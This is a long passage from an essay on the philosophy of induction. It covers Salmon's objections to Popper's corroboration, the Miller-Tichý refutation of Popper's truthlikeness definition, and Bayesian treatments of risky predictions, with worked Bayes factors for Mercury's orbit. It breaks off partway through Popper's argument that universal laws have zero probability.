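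Popper's first answer is a useful warning against certainty, but it makes less difference in practice than he suggests. A driver crossing a bridge depends on the theory of elasticity just as much if the engineer merely preferred it as if the engineer relied on it.

Salmon's main objection is to the second answer. Critical discussion might not be a rational way to predict, even if no other way is more rational. If all methods of prediction are equally unfounded, as a sceptic thinks, then nothing is more rational than believing fortune cookies either. Popper has said only that science is no worse a guide than fortune cookies, and he needs to show that it is a better one.

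Salmon also asks what the best-tested theory is best for. Popper's answer makes sense if the purpose is to explain things or decide what to test next. But if the purpose is to predict, Popper has already said that test results do not bear on a theory's future performance, and Salmon writes that he feels he has been "given the run-around".

Popper tried again by considering the decision instead of the theory. When someone proposes a course of action, rational people use the best-tested theories to criticise the proposal before they adopt it. A proposal that ignores those theories will fail, and if any proposal survives, it is rational to adopt it. Popper anticipated the question of why critics should judge a proposal by modern medicine rather than by phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals character. He answered that they should "adopt critical methods which have themselves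 withstood severe criticism".

Medicine does have a much better record than phrenology. But Salmon had asked why a good record is a reason to trust a theory with the next patient, and Popper answers by citing the record. Applying the rule to methods as well as theories does not answer the question. Salmon adds that he is subjecting Popper's method to severe criticism, as Popper recommends, so Popper can hardly reply that the method has already survived it.

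### Predictive content and predictive import

Salmon wrote that corroboration has predictive import when people make practical decisions. Popper objected to this wording, answering that theories have predictive import but statements about corroboration have none, "although they motivate and justify our preference" for one theory over another.

Salmon replied by distinguishing predictive content from predictive import. A statement has predictive content if it has consequences about the future, as "The balloon will move forward" and the laws of physics do. An instruction has no predictive content because it does not state anything, but it can still affect the future. For example, the sign "No smoking, please" may keep a room free of smoke for the next hour. Salmon calls this kind of effect predictive import.

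Salmon grants that a statement such as "this theory is the best corroborated" has no predictive content. But Popper tells people to use the best corroborated theory for practical predictions, and that instruction has a great deal of predictive import because it determines what they will expect and do. An instruction cannot be true or false, but one can still ask whether following it is a good way to get what one wants, which in this case is correct predictions. Salmon says that Popper has never shown why following it should help.

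This distinction seems to settle the exchange in Salmon's favour. Popper can fairly say that his reports of past tests contain no forecast, but then he needs something else to connect them with his advice, and using the word "justify" does not make that connection. Salmon suspected that Popper's confidence came from his faith in the regularity of nature.

Norton endorses Salmon's argument and applies it to climate change. Scientists who predict further warming want governments to believe them and act, but Norton thinks they would struggle to persuade anyone if all they could say for their theory was that nobody had refuted it yet. He adds that people have a basis for accepting a theory's prediction only if the theory is true or at least likely to be. That condition is too strict, because engineers use Newton's mechanics every day although physicists know it is false. Its errors are tiny for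 anything as slow as a lorry. A government needs a reason to think that a particular forecast is about right, and it could have one even if the models behind it were wrong in many details. Popper's account does not provide that kind of reason either.

### Miller: choosing without supporting reasons

David Miller, a philosopher at the University of Warwick and former research assistant to Popper, accepts much of what Salmon says but denies that it matters. In *Critical Rationalism* (1994) he argues that nobody ever has a good reason in favour of a theory, and that nobody needs one. In his view, a choice is rational if the person exposes the options to criticism and drops those that fail.

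Miller thinks that no argument can support its conclusion. Lee Kelly sets out the logic in a discussion of *Criticism of Salmon on Popper*, a blog post that defends Popper. If the premises A entail the conclusion X, then A is equivalent to "A and X", because adding X adds nothing new. So arguing from A to X is equivalent to arguing from "A and X" to X, which openly assumes what it is meant to prove. An argument that is not deductively valid has a different defect, since its premises could be true and its conclusion false. For Miller, arguments are useful for finding mistakes, by modus tollens.

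Kelly's equivalence is correct, but it shows only that a deduction cannot create support where there was none. A deduction can still pass on support that its premises already have. If I have good reason to trust a railway timetable, and the timetable implies that a train leaves at nine, then I have good reason to expect a train at nine. Miller would deny that I have any reason to trust the timetable, but he would need a separate argument for that, and Hume's is the obvious one.

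Whether people can do without supporting reasons is easiest to judge when a mistake would be fatal. The blogger Alan Forrester, who defends a view close to Miller's, answers Salmon in *Salmon on rational prediction* that justification is impossible, so Popper is not at fault for not providing it. A reader asked Forrester to imagine someone on an upper floor who must choose between taking the lift and jumping out of the window. If the past record of lifts has no bearing on the future, the reader wrote, that person might as well toss a coin. Forrester replied that an unrefuted theory implies that jumping will hurt the person, and that the idea that it will not is refuted because it contradicts this theory.

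The same reasoning also works in reverse. Every past observation agrees with the theory that heavy things have always fallen until now but will float from this moment on, so that theory is unrefuted too. It contradicts the idea that jumping will hurt her, so by Forrester's reasoning she could count that idea as refuted. To avoid this, he has to explain why she should start from one unrefuted theory and not the other.

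He does give a reason in the discussion of the earlier post, where he says that a theory must both agree with the facts and explain them well. "Poseidon makes the sea rough" is a bad explanation because it does not say how Poseidon does this or why only he matters. The theory that things will now start to float is bad in the same way, since it gives no cause for the change. Most scientists would probably dismiss it for this reason, and they would be right. But the woman at the window can use this standard only if good explanations are more likely to predict correctly than bad ones, which is a claim about the world that goes beyond every observation made so far.

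*Criticism of Salmon on Popper* also offers advice that does not depend on settling this question. People who cannot justify a forecast can still arrange to discover their mistakes early and correct them with little loss. Aircraft makers, for example, test components in wind tunnels and fit each aeroplane with a black box so that investigators can find out what went wrong. This is good advice for anyone who will get a second attempt, but it does not help the woman on the upper floor or the passengers on the flight that went wrong.

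### Musgrave: a reason for believing

Alan Musgrave, another of Popper's research assistants, thought that Popper needed to concede less than Miller concedes. He pointed out that "belief" can mean either what someone believes, such as the proposition that all emeralds are green, or the act of believing it. Philosophers have usually assumed that a reason for believing a proposition must also show that the proposition is true or probable. Musgrave rejected this assumption. He argued that it is reasonable to believe a hypothesis that has stood up to serious criticism better than its rivals, even though its survival does not show that it is true or even probable.

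This fits the way people talk about past mistakes. Physicists in 1920 did nothing unreasonable in believing Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, although it was slightly wrong. Musgrave can also answer Salmon that if it is reasonable to believe a theory, it is reasonable to believe the predictions that follow from it, and so to act on them.

One difficulty is that some reasons for an act of believing have no bearing on whether the belief is true. If somebody offers me a thousand pounds to believe that a bridge is safe, I have a reason to believe it, but not one that should make anybody drive across. Musgrave would say that surviving criticism is different, because critics are trying to find out whether the hypothesis is false. That is a good answer for past cases, where the criticism has shown that the hypothesis is not wrong. But if the criticism has no bearing on whether the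 hypothesis is right about the next case, it helps someone who wants to cross the bridge safely no more than the thousand pounds does.

One might also defend Musgrave's principle by its own standard, on the ground that it has survived more criticism than rival principles about what to believe. But a crystal gazer could defend the principle "believe what the crystal shows" in the same way, if the crystal showed that this principle was correct.

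### Closeness to the truth

Miller and Musgrave both try to do without any connection between passing tests and being true, but Popper had tried to make one. In *Conjectures and Refutations* he suggested that a high degree of corroboration indicates that a theory is close to the truth. He called this closeness verisimilitude, and a false theory can have more or less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates this with the number of planets in the solar system. There are eight, so it is false to say there are nine or nine billion, but nine is much closer to the truth.

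Popper also needed verisimilitude to explain how science progresses. If scientists can establish only that theories are false, the history of science looks like a list of failures. Verisimilitude allowed him to say that Einstein's theory could be an improvement on Newton's even if both are false. Agassi (1981), a former student of Popper's, says that Popper developed the theory of verisimilitude because of a deficiency in his theory of corroboration.

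If the connection held, it would largely answer Salmon. Past tests would indicate that a theory was close to the truth, and many of the predictions of such a theory should be at least roughly right. Some could still be wrong, since Newton's theory may be close to the truth and is wrong about Mercury's orbit. Popper had to explain what closeness to the truth is and why corroboration indicates it.

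He began with the first task. The content of a theory, in the sense he uses here, is the set of all the statements that follow from it. The true ones make up its truth content and the false ones its falsity content. A theory A is closer to the truth than a theory B if either of these conditions holds:

- A's truth content includes all of B's and something more, while A's falsity content includes nothing that B's does not.
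- A's falsity content is only a part of B's, while A's truth content includes all of B's.

In other words, A must gain some truths without gaining any falsehoods, or get rid of some falsehoods without losing any truths.

### The proof by Miller and Tichý

In 1974 Miller and the Czech logician Pavel Tichý independently proved that no false theory can meet either condition when the theory it is compared with is also false. Oddie and Cevolani (2022), in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*, give the proof in two short steps. It is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose that it is raining and windy, and that two forecasts are both false:

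- A: It is raining and it is not windy.
- B: It is not raining and it is not windy.

A gets one thing right and B gets nothing right, so A should come out closer to the truth.

The first step shows that A cannot gain a truth without also gaining a falsehood. A entails the truth "it is raining", which B does not. But A also entails the falsehood "it is not windy", and so it entails the two joined together, "it is raining and it is not windy". That compound statement is false because its second half is false. B does not entail it, because B would then have to entail that it is raining. So A has a false consequence that B lacks. The same construction works for any two false theories:

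a is a truth that A entails and B does not.
f is a falsehood that A entails.
Therefore "a and f" is a falsehood that A entails and B does not.

The second step shows that A cannot avoid one of B's falsehoods without losing a truth. B entails the falsehood "it is not raining", which A does not. So B also entails the weaker statement "it is windy or it is not raining", which is true because it is windy. A does not entail this statement. If it did, then since A also says that it is not windy, A would have to say that it is not raining. In general:

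g is a falsehood that B entails and A does not.
f is a falsehood that A entails.
Therefore "not-f or g" is a truth that B entails and A does not.

So A fails both conditions, and B fails them for the same reasons. On Popper's definition, neither forecast is closer to the truth than the other. The same is true of Newton's theory and the theory that planets move in squares, if both are false. The definition also implies that no false theory is as close to the truth as "it will rain or it will not", because that statement has no false consequences.

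If closeness to the truth depended on truth content alone, as Popper was tempted to hold, then of two false theories, the one that says more would be closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would then be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Adding any statement that did not already follow from a false theory, however absurd, would improve it.

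Popper admitted his mistake, saying he should have seen at once that when one false statement has more content than another, it has more false consequences as well as more true ones. He did not conclude that the problem was insoluble, and Agassi reports that he kept the general idea. Other philosophers have since proposed better definitions, for example by measuring how far the situation a theory describes differs from the actual one. On such a measure, forecast A is closer to the truth than B because it gets one of the two facts right. The proof therefore refutes Popper's definition, but it does not show that the idea of closeness to the truth makes no sense.

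### The "whiff" of inductivism

A better definition of closeness to the truth would still leave Popper's second task, which is to explain how anyone can recognise it. In his 1974 replies, he argued that if a theory such as Einstein's correctly predicts precise measurements that its predecessors did not, it would be a highly improbable coincidence if there were no truth in it. He noted that this argument assumes that the real world is more like the one modern theories describe than the one described by the theories they replaced. He conceded that there may be a "whiff" of inductivism here.

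Popper's concession was more serious than his wording suggests. It would be a strange coincidence if a theory that was badly wrong about the cases tested kept passing the tests. But the grue hypothesis has passed every test that anyone has made with an emerald, and this is no coincidence, because it agrees with the green hypothesis about every emerald examined so far. The argument from coincidence therefore supports a theory only for cases like those that scientists have tested. To extend it to other cases, Popper has to assume that they are like the tested ones in the relevant way, an assumption that Hume said nobody could justify.

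Lakatos urged Popper to assume openly, as a conjecture, that a higher degree of corroboration is a sign of greater closeness to the truth, just as birds above Columbus's ship were a sign of land. Without such a principle, he said, "well corroborated" is only an honorary title that scientists award in a game. He added that Popper's regress argument is no objection to the conjecture, because it works only against people who claim to have proved their principle.

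Lakatos was right about the regress, and Popper would have lost little by agreeing with him. Popper's position would then have been close to that of Russell, who also accepted assumptions that experience cannot establish. But Lakatos himself called his solution thin, and his principle favours the green and grue hypotheses about emeralds equally, because they are equally well corroborated. A jeweller who orders stones for 2051 needs a more specific assumption, such as that crystals with the same composition have the same colour whenever people dig them up.

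## Bayesian confirmation and its account of risky predictions

Bayesian confirmation assigns probabilities to hypotheses and counts evidence as confirming a hypothesis when it raises that probability. Its supporters can therefore say what Popper refused to say, that passing a test is a reason to expect a theory's next prediction to come true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, logicians have studied this approach more widely in recent years than any other inductive logic. Its supporters often add that it explains why Popper was right to value risky predictions.

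### The Bayes factor

Dividing both sides of Bayes's theorem by the prior shows how much a piece of evidence E changes the probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H|E) / P(H) = P(E|H) / P(E)

Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if E is more probable given H than without assuming H. If H entails E, then P(E|H) is 1, and the factor by which E raises the probability of H depends only on how surprising E was. A successful prediction that had a probability of 0.9 without assuming H multiplies the probability of H by about 1.11, while one that had a probability of 0.05 multiplies it by 20.

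To compare two hypotheses, we divide the theorem for one by the theorem for the other, and P(E) cancels:

P(H1|E) / P(H2|E) = [P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

The first ratio on the right is the Bayes factor and the second is the prior odds. In the urn example, a white ball was twice as probable if all the balls were white as if only half were. Each white ball therefore doubled the odds, and ten of them multiplied the odds by 1,024.

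Refutation, such as drawing a black ball, is the limiting case in which the evidence has zero probability if the theory is true, so the Bayes factor is zero. A Bayesian can treat less decisive failures the same way, as Dorling did with the moon's acceleration.

Evidence that confirms a theory does not always confirm the theory's other consequences. Earman and Salmon give the example of a chess tournament in which ten players have equal chances of winning. Five come from out of town (two junior men and three senior women) and five are local (a junior man, two junior women and two senior men). News that a woman has won raises the probability that an out-of-towner won from 1/2 to 3/5. But it lowers the probability that the winner was either an out-of-towner or a senior from 7/10 to 3/5, even though the second claim follows from the first. So anyone who wants to rely on a particular prediction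 has to check whether the evidence supports that prediction, as well as the theory.

### Why a precise prediction gains more

Suppose that a measurement could come out anywhere from 0 to 100. Theory A implies that the result will lie between 42 and 43, while theory B makes every part of the range equally likely. A result between 42 and 43 has a probability of 1 under A and 0.01 under B, so observing one gives a Bayes factor of 100 in favour of A. The same result would give a factor of only 10 over B to a vaguer theory that made all values from 40 to 50 equally likely.

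Theory A takes a greater risk in return for this. If B is true, A has a 99 per cent chance of being refuted and a 1 per cent chance of having its odds relative to B multiplied by 100. On average those odds stay the same, so nobody can expect to make a false theory look good just by making it precise.

*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) illustrates the same reasoning with printed mathematical tables. A compiler calculates 1,000 sines to five decimal places and rounds them to four. About 100 end in a 5, which can be rounded up or down, and he chooses at random each time. A competitor who copied the table would certainly match all of these roundings, while one who worked independently would have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of doing so. Biologists reason similarly about pseudogenes, stretches of DNA that resemble genes but no longer work. Humans and chimpanzees have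 nearly identical ones, which is strong evidence that both species inherited them from a common ancestor.

### Mercury's orbit

Jefferys, an astronomer, and Berger, a statistician, also calculate how strongly Mercury's orbit favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's. They take their figures from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity. Poor gave the unexplained movement as 41.6 ± 1.4 seconds of arc per century and Einstein's prediction as 42.9. Jefferys and Berger take the 1.4 to be a "probable error", the margin within which half of all measurements fall. A probable error equals 0.6745 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 2.1, which they round to 2.0.

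If general relativity is true, measurements should follow a normal curve centred on 42.9. Because the movement can take any value, the calculation uses the height of the curve at 41.6, called the probability density:

1/(2.0 × √(2π)) × exp(−(41.6 − 42.9)²/(2 × 2.0²)) = 0.1615

The rival is Newton's theory with an adjustable addition, such as Vulcan, a ring of dust or a changed law of gravity. Someone could adjust any of these to fit almost any movement, so it is harder to say what the rival predicts. Jefferys and Berger assume that small effects are more likely than large ones and that the orbit could shift forwards or backwards. They use a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50, because anything that shifted Mercury's orbit by as much as 100 seconds would have noticeably disturbed Venus, the earth and Mars as well. Allowing for the error of measurement gives a standard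 deviation of √(50² + 2²), or 50.04. The height of this curve at 41.6 is 0.00564, so

Bayes factor = 0.1615 / 0.00564 = 28.6

Rounding the standard deviation of the measurement makes little difference, since the unrounded value gives a factor of 28.0. The precision of the measurement matters more. With the figures of 43 and 45 ± 5 that were current in 1915, and 5 as the standard deviation, the factor is only about 14. If Poor had reported 30 instead of 41.6, with the same margin of error, the odds would have shifted against Einstein by a factor of about 36 million. That result would not have logically contradicted general relativity, because a normal curve never reaches zero, but any physicist would have treated it as a refutation.

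The figure of 50 is a rough guess, but Jefferys and Berger show that the conclusion does not depend on it. The factor is at least 27.76 whatever standard deviation they choose for the rival, and at least 15 for any curve that is symmetrical about zero and falls away on both sides. The symmetry does favour Einstein, however. A planet or ring inside Mercury's orbit would push the orbit forwards, so those hypotheses rule out the values in the half of the curve below zero. Removing that half lowers the factor from 28.6 to about 14, which is still evidence for Einstein but not overwhelming.

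### The penalty on adjustable theories

The measurement favours Einstein's theory even though the adjustable rival can fit it better. Adjusted to give exactly 41.6, the rival has a density of 0.1995 at that value, about 1.24 times Einstein's 0.1615. But before anyone knew the measurement, nothing favoured that adjustment over many others, and averaging over all of them reduces the rival's density by a factor of 35. Dividing 35 by 1.24 gives the Bayes factor of about 28.6. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection*, a course page for physicists, calls such a penalty by its usual name, an Ockham factor. The name comes from Ockham's razor, the medieval principle that one should not assume more than one needs.

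Popper measures simplicity by counting parameters, whereas the Ockham factor depends on how much wider a parameter's range was beforehand than the range the data allow. The penalty is tiny for a parameter that other experiments have already measured precisely, and large for one that could have had any value over a huge range. This penalty seems a better reason to distrust an adjustable theory than the number of its parameters, as the single-parameter sine rules showed.

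The penalty is automatic only if we judge the adjustable theory as a whole family of hypotheses. Someone could propose, after seeing the data, that the sun has exactly the ring of dust that produces 41.6 seconds. This hypothesis has no adjustable parameter, and it assigns the data a probability density of 0.1995, which is higher than the density Einstein's theory assigns. A Bayesian has to answer that the hypothesis started with a tiny prior, since it was one of very many possible rings. This is reasonable, but the penalty on the ad hoc hypothesis then comes from the prior.

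### Claims that Bayes completes Popper

Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, uses the cases of Neptune and Mercury to argue that Bayesian model comparison supplies the mathematics that Popper's philosophy lacked. On this view, scientists eliminate a theory when it gives the data a far lower probability than a rival does, and a test is severe when the competing theories give its possible results very different probabilities. Mayo, by contrast, defines severity by how often a test would expose an error.

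For Neptune, Costa compares the hypothesis that an unseen planet disturbed Uranus with the hypothesis that the deviations were only errors of observation:

Bayes factor = 1/√(1 + λ) × exp(½ × z² × λ/(1 + λ))

Here z measures how closely the deviations match the pattern the planet would cause, and λ measures how wide a range of effects the planet hypothesis allows, relative to observational error. The first term is the Ockham factor. If λ is 99, a poor match with z = 1 gives 0.16, which counts against the planet hypothesis, while a close match with z = 6 gives about 5.5 million in its favour.

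The formula shows how an extra hypothesis can be justified, but Costa does not apply it to any observations of Uranus. It takes the planet's position as given, although Le Verrier had to infer it from the same deviations, which should increase the penalty. Because the only alternative considered is observational error, the comparison cannot show that astronomers were right to blame a planet rather than Newton's law.

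For Mercury, Costa calculates a Bayes factor of about 6 × 10¹⁷ in favour of Einstein, though the stated inputs actually give about 7.5 × 10¹⁷. The movement of the orbit accounts for a factor of only about 400. The rest comes from the failed searches for Vulcan, which Costa treats as a measurement of Vulcan's effect on Mercury, with a result of zero and a standard deviation of 5 seconds of arc. Nothing in the history of the searches supports that standard deviation, and doubling it to 10 cuts the Bayes factor to about 1.8 million. Astronomers looking for a planet during an eclipse either see it or miss it. If they had one chance in 1,000 of missing a planet heavy enough to explain the orbit, the searches could raise the factor of 400 to at most about 400,000. The evidence still favours Einstein strongly, but the size of Costa's Bayes factor mostly reflects the choice of a normal curve for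 the searches.

Costa also credits the later Popper with the view that scientists reject a theory only when they have a better one. That view is closer to Lakatos's. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, a reproducible effect that contradicts a theory is enough to reject it. The two cases support the more limited claim that Bayes factors agree with many of Popper's judgements about good and bad tests. Popper would not have called this a completion of his work, since he denied that passing tests makes a theory probable.

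King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues more bluntly that Popper was wrong to reject assigning probabilities to hypotheses, because evidence commonly changes how confident it is rational to be in a hypothesis without proving or refuting it. Adam, a laboratory robot that King helped to build, revised such probabilities as it proposed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. He thinks Popper was right about risky predictions, because a successful one has a large Bayes factor. This is also a reason to prefer experiments whose outcomes have very different probabilities under the rival hypotheses.

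Probabilities also let us forecast when several theories remain plausible, by weighting each theory's prediction by its posterior. For example, if a theory with a posterior of 0.75 gives rain a probability of 0.9, and its only rival gives rain 0.4, the forecast is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4, or about 0.78. Popper had no counterpart to this calculation. The forecast is only as good as the posteriors, though, and getting them involves three well-known difficulties.

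### Where the priors come from

The probability a physicist assigns to general relativity depends on her prior odds as well as on the Bayes factor of 28.6. If she considers only Einstein's theory and the adjustable rival and thinks them equally likely at first, the probability of Einstein's theory rises to 0.97. If she gives the rival prior odds of 100 to 1, because Newton's theory had succeeded for two centuries, it rises to only 0.22.

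Some Bayesians see nothing wrong with this, since scientists disagree about how plausible theories are. Others, following Laplace and Jeffreys, look for standard priors that everyone could use, but Jefferys and Berger admit that no method of choosing them works for every problem. The choice of prior can even rule out a hypothesis in advance. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) gives the example of the hypothesis that a treatment makes no difference to the average patient. If a statistician spreads the prior smoothly over all possible effect sizes, an effect of exactly zero has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that probability.

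The usual reply is that enough evidence eventually outweighs the priors. Three independent results as strong as Mercury's would multiply the odds by about 23,000, so even a physicist who started at 1,000 to 1 against Einstein's theory would end up giving it a probability of 0.96. This works only if both physicists give the theory a prior above zero and agree on the likelihoods, and only if the competing theories make different predictions about the evidence. The green and grue hypotheses make the same predictions until 2050, so each green emerald found before then has a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves the odds between them unchanged.

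A Bayesian can give the grue hypothesis a low prior because it is less simple. But King concedes that simplicity depends on the language used to state a hypothesis, and Goodman had made the same point about "grue" and "bleen". So a Bayesian jeweller can have a reason to expect green stones in 2051 that Popper would not give her, but it comes from her prior rather than from the emeralds she has observed.

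### Theories that nobody has thought of

In science, unlike in the urn example, we don't know all the possibilities. A Bayesian who wants the probability of a theory, rather than just a comparison with one rival, therefore needs a "catch-all" hypothesis that some other theory is true. The British statistician Barnard raised this problem with Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), a reprint of a discussion first published in 1962. Barnard said that probabilities have to add up to one over all the possibilities, and that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

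Mercury shows how large the problem is. Suppose Einstein's theory and the adjustable rival each have a prior of 0.4, and the catch-all has 0.2. Einstein's theory then has a posterior of 0.95 if the unknown theories predict Mercury's movement no better than the adjustable rival, but only 0.61 if they predict exactly 41.6. Nobody in 1921 could say which assumption was closer to the truth, for the reason that led Salmon to call such questions intractable.

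The Bayes factor between the two known theories is 28.6 in either case, which is enough for someone who only has to choose between them. But an engineer who wants to know whether to trust the better theory needs more than this comparison, because a theory can be far more probable than its only known rival and still be improbable.

### Evidence that was already known

By 1915 astronomers had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years. If this evidence, E, is certain, then P(E) and P(E|H) are both 1, so P(H|E) equals P(H) and E confirms nothing. Popper's measure of corroboration has the same problem. Yet most physicists regarded explaining Mercury's orbit as one of the great successes of general relativity.

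Earman and Salmon discuss a reply by Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey. Before he did the calculation, Einstein was not certain that his equations entailed the missing 43 seconds. Garber and Jeffrey suggest that learning this logical fact raised his confidence in the theory. Earman and Salmon object that this explains Einstein's psychology, not the strength of the evidence. The orbit would be no worse as evidence if historians found a manuscript showing that he saw the result as soon as he wrote down the equations.

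The other reply is to ask how probable the evidence would have been for someone who did not know it. Jefferys and Berger do this when they base their standard deviation of 50 on what astronomers knew about other planets and leave out Mercury's measured movement. This seems the better answer, but it is hard to say what odds an astronomer who had never heard of the discrepancy would have given Vulcan or the dust ring, since he might never have thought of them.

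### Testing the model itself

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi take a middle position in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2011). They use Bayes's theorem to estimate unknown quantities within a model, but not to decide whether the model is true. To decide that, they compare the model with the data, in a way that draws more on Popper.

Their main reason is that every available model in social science is false, and updating does not reveal this. Suppose that 70 per cent of the balls in an urn are white, but a statistician considers only the hypotheses that 50 per cent are white and that 90 per cent are. She draws 100 balls, replacing each one, and gets 70 white. The Bayes factor is about 1,260 in favour of 50 per cent, so if she started with equal priors, she now gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.999. Yet an urn that is half white would produce 70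 or more white balls only about 4 times in 100,000. She is nearly certain of a false hypothesis because the only alternative she considered fits the data even worse. Gelman and Shalizi add that including a catch-all hypothesis does not solve the problem, because it can change the posteriors substantially and nobody knows what likelihood to give it.

They also distrust Bayes factors, because these can depend heavily on parts of the prior that hardly affect anything else. In the Mercury calculation, widening the adjustable rival's standard deviation from 50 to 5,000 changes its best estimate of the unexplained movement only from 41.5 to 41.6, but raises the Bayes factor in favour of Einstein from 28.6 to about 2,000. Jefferys and Berger's lower bounds protect their conclusion against this, but many published Bayes factors have no such bounds.

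Gelman and Shalizi instead recommend what statisticians call a posterior predictive check. Suppose that a town has had 50 wet days out of 100, and a statistician wants to forecast its weather. The check has five steps:

1. She writes down a model, including a prior. Here the model is that every day has the same probability p of being wet, whatever happened the day before, and that all values of p are equally likely at first.
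2. She updates on the record. The posterior for p centres on 0.5, and p has a 95 per cent probability of lying between about 0.40 and 0.60.
3. A computer picks a value of p at random from this posterior and uses it to simulate 100 days of weather.
4. The computer repeats the third step thousands of times, with a fresh value of p each time.
5. She chooses a feature of the data that matters for her purpose, and sees whether the real record looks like the simulated ones.

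Suppose she chooses the number of changes between wet and dry from one day to the next. In the simulated records this number is usually between 39 and 59. In the real record it is 30, and fewer than one simulation in 1,000 has so few changes. The model is wrong because wet days in this town come in spells. The narrow posterior for p did not reveal this error, which matters for forecasting. The model gives rain tomorrow a probability of about 0.5 whatever today's weather, but in the record the weather stayed the same from one day to the next about 70 per cent of the time.

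The choice of feature matters. If she had compared the number of wet days, the model would have passed easily, because she had already fitted p to that number. Statisticians disagree about how often these checks miss real faults. Gelman and Shalizi accept Mayo's point that passing a check gives a model little support unless the check was severe.

Unlike a Bayes factor, the check does not require a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi point out that by 1900 physicists could tell from Mercury's orbit and several other anomalies that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. They also cite Gelman's work on American state elections. Researchers usually assumed that redrawing electoral districts shifted the advantage towards one party by a constant amount. A graph of the data against this model showed instead that new boundaries mainly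 reduced whatever advantage either party already had. The graph refuted the old model and suggested what to try in its place.

The prior can also be tested, since it helps determine what the simulated data look like. Gelman and Shalizi therefore treat it as one more assumption, which need not express anybody's beliefs. They avoid much of the dispute about where priors come from, but they also give up the claim that the posterior measures how probable a theory is. King wants probabilities for theories but recommends the same checks, because he accepts that the true theory is generally not among those scientists are considering.

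Gelman and Shalizi call their approach close to Popper's, though they think his account of testing needs substantial changes because modus tollens does not apply to models that give only probabilities. They agree with him that there is no general logic of induction. Like Norton, they hold that an inference from a sample depends on facts about the case, such as whether someone drew the sample at random. But they also say that when a model passes severe tests, the conclusions drawn from it become more credible, which is the step Salmon challenged Popper to justify. They have to justify it with facts about the case. If the statistician adds spells of rain to her model and it then passes every check, she has good reason to trust its forecasts as long as the town's climate stays the same, but she needs separate evidence that it will.

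## Popper's arguments against giving theories probabilities

Popper argued that probability is the wrong measure of a scientific theory, because good theories are improbable and the laws of nature have a probability of zero. Many Bayesians admit that their posteriors depend on priors they cannot fully justify, but Popper thought that better priors would not help. In 1983 he and David Miller added that evidence never gives a theory inductive support, even when it makes the theory more probable.

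### High content and low probability

Popper's oldest argument extends his point that a theory which forbids more is less probable before anyone looks at the evidence. The same is true afterwards:

1. If theory A entails theory B, then B is true whenever A is.
2. So P(A|E) can never be higher than P(B|E), whatever the evidence E.
3. A says at least as much as B, and usually more.
4. So someone who wants the most probable theory should never prefer A to B, and would do best to keep weakening the theory until it says nothing.
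5. Scientists want theories that say a great deal.
6. So they are not looking for the most probable theory.

Popper concluded that in science "we do not aim at high probability".

The argument is sound, but few Bayesians want only high probability. A farmer may prefer a forecast that gives a 0.6 probability of rain between two and three tomorrow to one that gives a 0.999 probability of rain at some time this year. Bayesian decision theory allows for this by multiplying the value of a correct answer by its probability.

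Another reply is to judge a theory by how much the evidence raises its probability. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and reports that the number is higher than four. The probability of "it is a six" rises from 1/6 to 1/2, while that of "it is even" stays at 1/2. The bolder statement gains more probability, but it does not become more probable than the weaker one.

This reply does not always favor the bolder theory. In *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, Earman and Salmon compare a hypothesis H with "H and X", where X is some further claim. If H entails the evidence E, its probability rises by P(H) × (1/P(E) − 1). The same formula holds for "H and X", which has a lower prior, so its probability rises by less. This result is reasonable if X is the claim that the moon is made of cheese, but it also holds if X extends a law from the planets to all heavenly bodies. The bolder theory gains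 more probability only if it predicts the evidence better than the weaker one.

Scientists also rarely have to choose between a theory and one of its own consequences. Neither Einstein's theory nor Newton's theory with an adjustable addition entails the other, and Mercury's orbit made Einstein's more precise theory more probable for anyone who started with equal priors. Popper's rule is even useful to someone who needs only a prediction, because a prediction that follows from a theory is at least as probable as the theory, and may be far more probable. A bridge can be nearly certain to hold even if the theory used to design it is almost certainly not exactly true.

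### Evidence that rival theories share

In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) added an argument about theories that entail the same evidence. The Bayes factor between two such theories is 1, so the evidence may make both more probable but leaves their order unchanged. Popper called this result "shattering". His example is a million white swans, all seen in Greece, Italy or France. One theory is that all swans are white. The other is that swans are white in those three countries, red in England and Scandinavia, green in Central Asia, blue in Africa and black in Australia. The million swans do not favour either theory. *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) repeats the argument and concludes that people do discover general laws, but cannot be using the probability calculus to do it.

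The theorem is correct, but it does not count against Bayesians in particular. No method based only on how well theories fit the evidence can separate two theories that fit it equally well. Popper's measure of corroboration cannot either, as the example of the green and grue emeralds showed. A Bayesian can at least use priors to prefer the theory that swans are white everywhere. King says that a specific theory with independent reasons behind it deserves a higher prior than an arbitrary and complicated one built to fit the data. The question of where priors come from remains, but Popper has no better way to reject the theory of the coloured swans as a forecast.

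Popper's other example is weaker. He says that all the evidence available in 1917, including Mercury's orbit, left the order of Newton's and Einstein's theories by probability unchanged. But the theorem applies only when both theories entail the evidence, and Newton's theory did not entail the missing 43 seconds of arc in Mercury's orbit.

### Zero probability for universal laws

In an appendix to the English edition of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argues that in an infinite universe every universal law has a probability of zero. In outline:

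1. A law is true only if every one of its instances is true. "All swans are white" says of each region of space and time that it contains no swan of another colour.
2. Before any evidence, each instance has some probability p that is less than 1.
3. Before any evidence, the instances are independent, so that the truth of one does not affect the probability of another.
4. So the probability that the first n instances are all true is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ.
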